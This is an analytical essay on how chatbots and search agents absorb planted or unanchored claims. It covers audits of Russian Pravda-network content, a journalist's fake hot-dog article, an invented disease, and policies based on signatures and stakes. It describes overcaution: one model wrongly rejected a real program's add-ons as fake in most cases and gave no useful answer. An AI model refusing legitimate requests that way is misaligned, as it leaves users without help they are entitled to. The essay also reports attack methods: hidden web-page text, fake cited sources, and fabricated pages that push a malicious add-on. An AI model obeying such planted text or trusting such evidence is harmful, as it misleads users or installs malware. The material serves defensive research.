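Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, several times each, from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came from questions about details that the mainstream press had not covered, so the team blames "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, rather than successful manipulation. They also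 criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

The two explanations overlap, because an attacker can create a void by inventing a story that nobody else has covered. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated an insult falsely attributed to the speaker of Moldova's parliament. Perplexity cited social media posts as evidence.

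NewsGuard also runs regular audits with false claims from the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) give the third and fourth results in the table. The last result comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), for which NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran.

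| Audit | Claims tested | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Pravda network | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | False claims in the news | Over 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | State-backed false stories | About 25% |

The audits used different questions and definitions of failure, so the table does not show a trend. NPR, for instance, counted muddled answers as failures. It also found that chatbots challenged a false story more often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results challenged it less often.

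In NPR's test, Meta AI wrongly attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine, which had never reported it. ChatGPT did better with a petition in Taiwan, noting that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media.

One person can plant a claim without a government's help. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Germain describes spending 20 minutes writing an article that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, then posting it on his own website. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI products repeated the claim within a day, while Claude did not. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he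 got the idea from a tip that people were already doing this. A signature would not have exposed the article, because Germain did write it and publish it on his own site.

In 2024, scientists invented an eye disease called bixonimania and posted fake research about it. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* reports that the papers listed the "University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad" as their funder. Chatbots still presented the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. An agent that read the papers properly could have rejected them without any provenance system.

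### Sourcing errors when nobody is lying

Assistants also misattribute genuine news. For the European Broadcasting Union and BBC study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. About 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attribution, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than in the BBC's first round, earlier the same year.

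Later studies still find errors. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites research from May 2026 that found all four chatbots unreliable on news and ranked ChatGPT worst at crediting the outlets it used. In tests by Full Fact, Grok wrongly treated a Manchester City Council lease notice as evidence that preparations for "Number 10 North" had begun before Andy Burnham's election to Parliament. A valid signature from the council would not have prevented that mistake, because Grok drew the wrong conclusion from the notice.

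### Whether any agent checks signatures

No widely used agent appears to check signatures or content credentials on text before relying on it, and most could not do so with the material they receive. In the search set-up that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent receives a web address, a title, a short snippet and, when available, the text extracted from the page for each result. It does not receive a C2PA manifest stored in the page's HTML head.

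Neither the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links agents to tools, nor Agent2Agent (A2A), which links agents to one another, has a field for the evidence behind a claim. Kadaboina notes that an MCP tool result is a block of content and an A2A message is plain text. The invisible characters C2PA uses to attach provenance to text might survive extraction, but attackers also use invisible characters to hide instructions from human readers, so a careful developer has a good reason to delete them.

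It would be fairly easy to let agents check signatures. A program that fetches pages could verify a signature in a fraction of a second and tell the agent who signed the page, when, and whether the signature is valid. The program has to pass this information separately from the page's text, because anyone can type "signature valid" into an article. Agents could then remove one obstacle to adoption, since they don't need a browser plug-in and won't ignore a label as an impatient reader might.

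### What a missing signature is worth

Suppose an agent finds an unsigned page that seems to come from the local newspaper. If the newspaper signs a share s of its genuine pages and forgers can't sign, the earlier formula for the odds of forgery implies that the missing signature multiplies the odds that the page is genuine by 1 − s. At s = 2%, the odds barely change, falling to 0.98 of what they were. At s = 90%, they fall to a tenth of what they were, so an agent that was 99% sure the page was genuine should still be about 91% sure.

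This assumes that signatures reach the agent. If only a share k of them survive copying and extraction, the factor becomes 1 − sk.

| Genuine pages signed | All signatures arrive | One in ten arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.90 |

With today's search tools, then, an agent should draw almost no conclusion from a missing signature, even for a newspaper that signs everything.

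The right value of s is the publisher's own, not the industry average. Suppose a newspaper announces in a signed file on its website that every article since January carries a signature. An agent that fetches an unsigned article dated March directly from an address claiming to be the newspaper's then has strong grounds for suspicion. For a newspaper that signs nothing, s = 0, and a missing signature gives no grounds for suspicion.

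"Genuine" here means only that the newspaper published the page. The agent should not multiply the odds that the plant lost 400 jobs by the same factor, because the figure could be correct on a forged page or wrong on a genuine one.

### Why ten copies count about once

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All had passed an automatic check for correctness, but 33.2% cited several pages that went back to a single origin. In another 12.5%, the sources conflicted and the answer didn't mention it.

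If one report of 400 lost jobs raises an agent's confidence in that figure from 50% to 75%, nine copies made without checking should leave its confidence at 75%, because the sites that copied the report would have printed 400 whether or not the figure was true.

The copies add a little evidence if the people who made them sometimes check. If each of the nine had a 5% chance of noticing a false figure and dropping the story, then the fact that all nine ran it multiplies the odds that the figure is true by 1/0.95⁹ ≈ 1.6. The agent should then be about 83% sure. Even that is too high, because a search for "400 jobs" does not find the sites that considered the story and rejected it.

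Attackers benefit when an agent counts dependent pages as separate sources. The most effective attack in Chen and colleagues' tests used a fake institution, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both. It succeeded in 37% of cases on average across the 13 models, although the pages openly depended on one another. People make the same mistake. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts a fraud in Hong Kong from early 2024, in which an employee made large transfers after a video meeting with several senior colleagues. Criminals had fabricated the whole meeting, so the colleagues' apparent agreement came from one source.

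Models can learn to check whether cited sources are independent of each other. Zhao and colleagues built a scoring method that checks this, among other things, and whether the answer deals properly with disagreement. They trained a small model to apply the method, then used that model's scores to train another model to write answers. The share of answers that reached the top three of seven levels rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. The method measures how well an answer uses its evidence but doesn't check whether the answer is true.

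Provenance records could make it easier to count independent sources for a claim. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) proposes that search systems store which text derives from which, so that many rewrites of one account get an appropriate weight. For an agent, records of these links may be more useful than signatures, since ten signed texts can all repeat the same mistake from one source.

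### Four policies

The simplest policy is to refuse every unanchored claim. At its best, it keeps planted pages from influencing answers, and users know exactly what the agent will accept. Refusing does prevent some errors. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, while the share of answers with false claims rose from 18% to 35%. But the share of responses that were neither refusals nor false also rose, from 51% to 65%. Those chatbots refused for reasons other than provenance, so the figures are only a rough guide to this policy's effects. On today's web, refusing unanchored claims would exclude nearly everything, though a signed version of Germain's article would pass.

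The second policy treats an unanchored claim as ordinary testimony. People believe a stranger's directions because strangers seldom have a reason to lie about them. An agent would similarly consider the source's track record, its motives, the plausibility of the claim and the number of independent origins. This policy uses all the evidence and needs no new infrastructure. But it depends on the judgements that models made badly in the tests above. A track record also helps only if the page comes from the source it names, as Meta AI's answer about Le Point shows.

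An agent could also use the claim but label it. Labeling takes little effort, loses no information and leaves the decision to the user. But if almost every claim is unanchored, users will soon stop noticing a label that only marks a claim as unanchored. A label such as "One local newspaper reports this, and three other sites copied it" is much more useful. Placement matters too. Meta AI's answer about the soldiers mentioned that official confirmation was missing, but only in the sixth paragraph.

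The fourth policy sets the standard of evidence by what could go wrong. Orban gives a simple model of the choice. Let p be the chance that the claim is true, U the benefit of acting on a true claim, L the loss from acting on a false one, and C the cost of checking first. The three options are worth:

- pU − (1 − p)L for acting at once
- pU − C for checking first
- 0 for waiting.

Checking is better than acting at once when C is less than (1 − p)L. An agent should therefore skip the check only if

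p > 1 − C/L.

The table applies this rule to three cases with invented costs.

| Claim | Loss if false | Cost of checking | Confidence needed to skip the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restaurant is open until ten | €20 | €2 | 90% |
| A supplier has new bank details | €50,000 | €5 | 99.99% |
| The dose of a drug is 5 mg | €1,000,000 | €5 | 99.9995% |

This policy directs effort to where errors would cause large losses, but somebody has to estimate those losses, and an attacker may split one dangerous action into several that look harmless. Orban's model also assumes that checks are always right and that waiting does no harm. The assumption about waiting is plainly wrong in a medical emergency.

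### Opening hours, a dose and a bank account

| Policy | Opening hours | Drug dose | Bank-detail change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No answer, though the restaurant's site is probably right | No answer unless the official text is signed | No payment, unless the fraudster's email has a valid signature |
| Weigh as testimony | The restaurant's site, compared with recent reviews | Risky if many health sites copied one error | Risky if the email imitates a familiar supplier |
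| Use with a label | "Open until ten, according to its website" | A warning that the patient may skip | Useless if the agent pays without asking |
| Set by stakes | Answers at once | Checks the official product information | Calls the supplier before paying |

A restaurant is the obvious authority on its own opening hours. *AX is the New AEO* (2026), a study of how easily agents can read business websites, describes a business's own readable site as the one source the business can vouch for. An agent that refused to use the site because it has no signature would help nobody, and a signature wouldn't show whether the owner had updated the page for a public holiday.

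An agent giving a drug dose needs both provenance and judgement. A medicines regulator's signature on the product information would rule out a page on which someone had changed "0.5 mg" to "5 mg". But the right dose also depends on the patient's age, weight, kidney function and other medicines, and the signed document doesn't contain those details. An agent that checked the signature and then quoted the standard adult dose for a child would be dangerously wrong.

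A signature is most likely to mislead an agent when an email asks it to change a supplier's bank details. A criminal who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can send an email with a valid DKIM signature. The agent should call the supplier on a number it already had, because the number in the email may reach the criminal. The call is a second, independent route to the supplier, so it works just as well if the email has no signature.

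Setting the standard by the stakes gives the best results in all three cases, but it requires an estimate of p, which has to come from weighing testimony, and the user still needs a label explaining what the answer is based on. With these in place, the agent should refuse only when an error would be serious and it has no way to check the claim.

### Believing a claim and obeying an instruction

The supplier's email contains a claim, "Our bank details have changed", and an instruction, "Please pay future invoices to the new account". The agent has to treat them separately, because it could believe that the account has changed and still have no authority to pay €50,000 into it. That authority comes from the user or from the company whose accounts the agent manages, never from the text it is reading.

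A valid signature on a supplier's email shows only that the supplier's mail server sent those words. An agent still needs evidence to judge whether the email's claim is true, and it should use the company's payment rules to decide whether to pay. Likewise, if a hotel's signed web page contained the sentence "AI agents must book the deluxe room", the signature would prove only that the hotel had written it. It can be fine for an agent to follow an unsigned instruction if the user asked it to, as when someone tells it to scale up the recipe on a particular blog.

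Models now seem better at ignoring planted instructions than at doubting planted evidence. Chen and colleagues hid text in web pages where human visitors would not see it. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden commands to recommend a product succeeded in 2.3% of cases, while hidden text that presented the recommendation as a factual finding succeeded in 18.2%. Unlike a command addressed to an AI, a false statement does not look out of place in a web page.

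False evidence can also lead an agent to act, even when it contains no command. In another test, three fake sources described an invented "skill", an add-on that gives an agent new abilities. GPT-5.5 recommended installing it in 16 of 18 cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. An agent that obeys only its user could still install malicious software this way, because the user asked for the best add-on and the agent relied on false pages. A developer therefore needs both a rule that text from web pages never counts as a command and a higher standard of evidence before the agent installs or deletes anything or makes a payment.

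### What strictness costs

The organisations most likely to sign text are governments, broadcasters and large companies. If the owner of the plant signs a press release saying that 340 people left voluntarily, and a former worker writes in an unsigned post that managers forced them out, an agent that accepts only signed claims will report only the company's version. Schuster and colleagues warn that special interests can capture institutions, and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. Orban adds that a corrupt institution with perfect signatures is more dangerous than an honest one with poor signatures, because the valid signatures give false assurance.

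Strict agents also tend to reject claims about anything new, including true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in Chen and colleagues' main test but performed poorly when there was no attack. When asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program, it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases and gave no useful answer in any of them. When four of the tasks were made read-only, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking flights, the false rejections stopped, so the model was already taking the stakes into account. It still gave no useful answer in three of the four.

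A new program, a newly described disease and an invented hot-dog championship all first appear on a few recent pages, with no independent confirmation. A rule that rejects Germain's article for those reasons will also reject the first report of a real outbreak. Later confirmation can distinguish the real from the invented, so an agent should keep an early report as a lead and search again.

Too much doubt can also help wrongdoers, who can dismiss genuine records as fakes when people believe nothing. Ferrara warns that societies may drift into either credulity or this kind of cynicism. Checking everything isn't a solution either. Orban imagines an environmental agency that used to receive 200 permit applications a year, each needing 40 hours of checking, and now receives 2,000 that AI helped to write. The work grows from 8,000 hours to 80,000, and without more staff, honest applicants wait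 along with dishonest ones.

In the plant example, the agent could describe the former worker's post as an unsigned statement by someone who says they worked there, and look for accounts from other workers. If a second worker with no link to the first described the same pressure to leave, that would be better evidence than ten signed copies of the company's press release.
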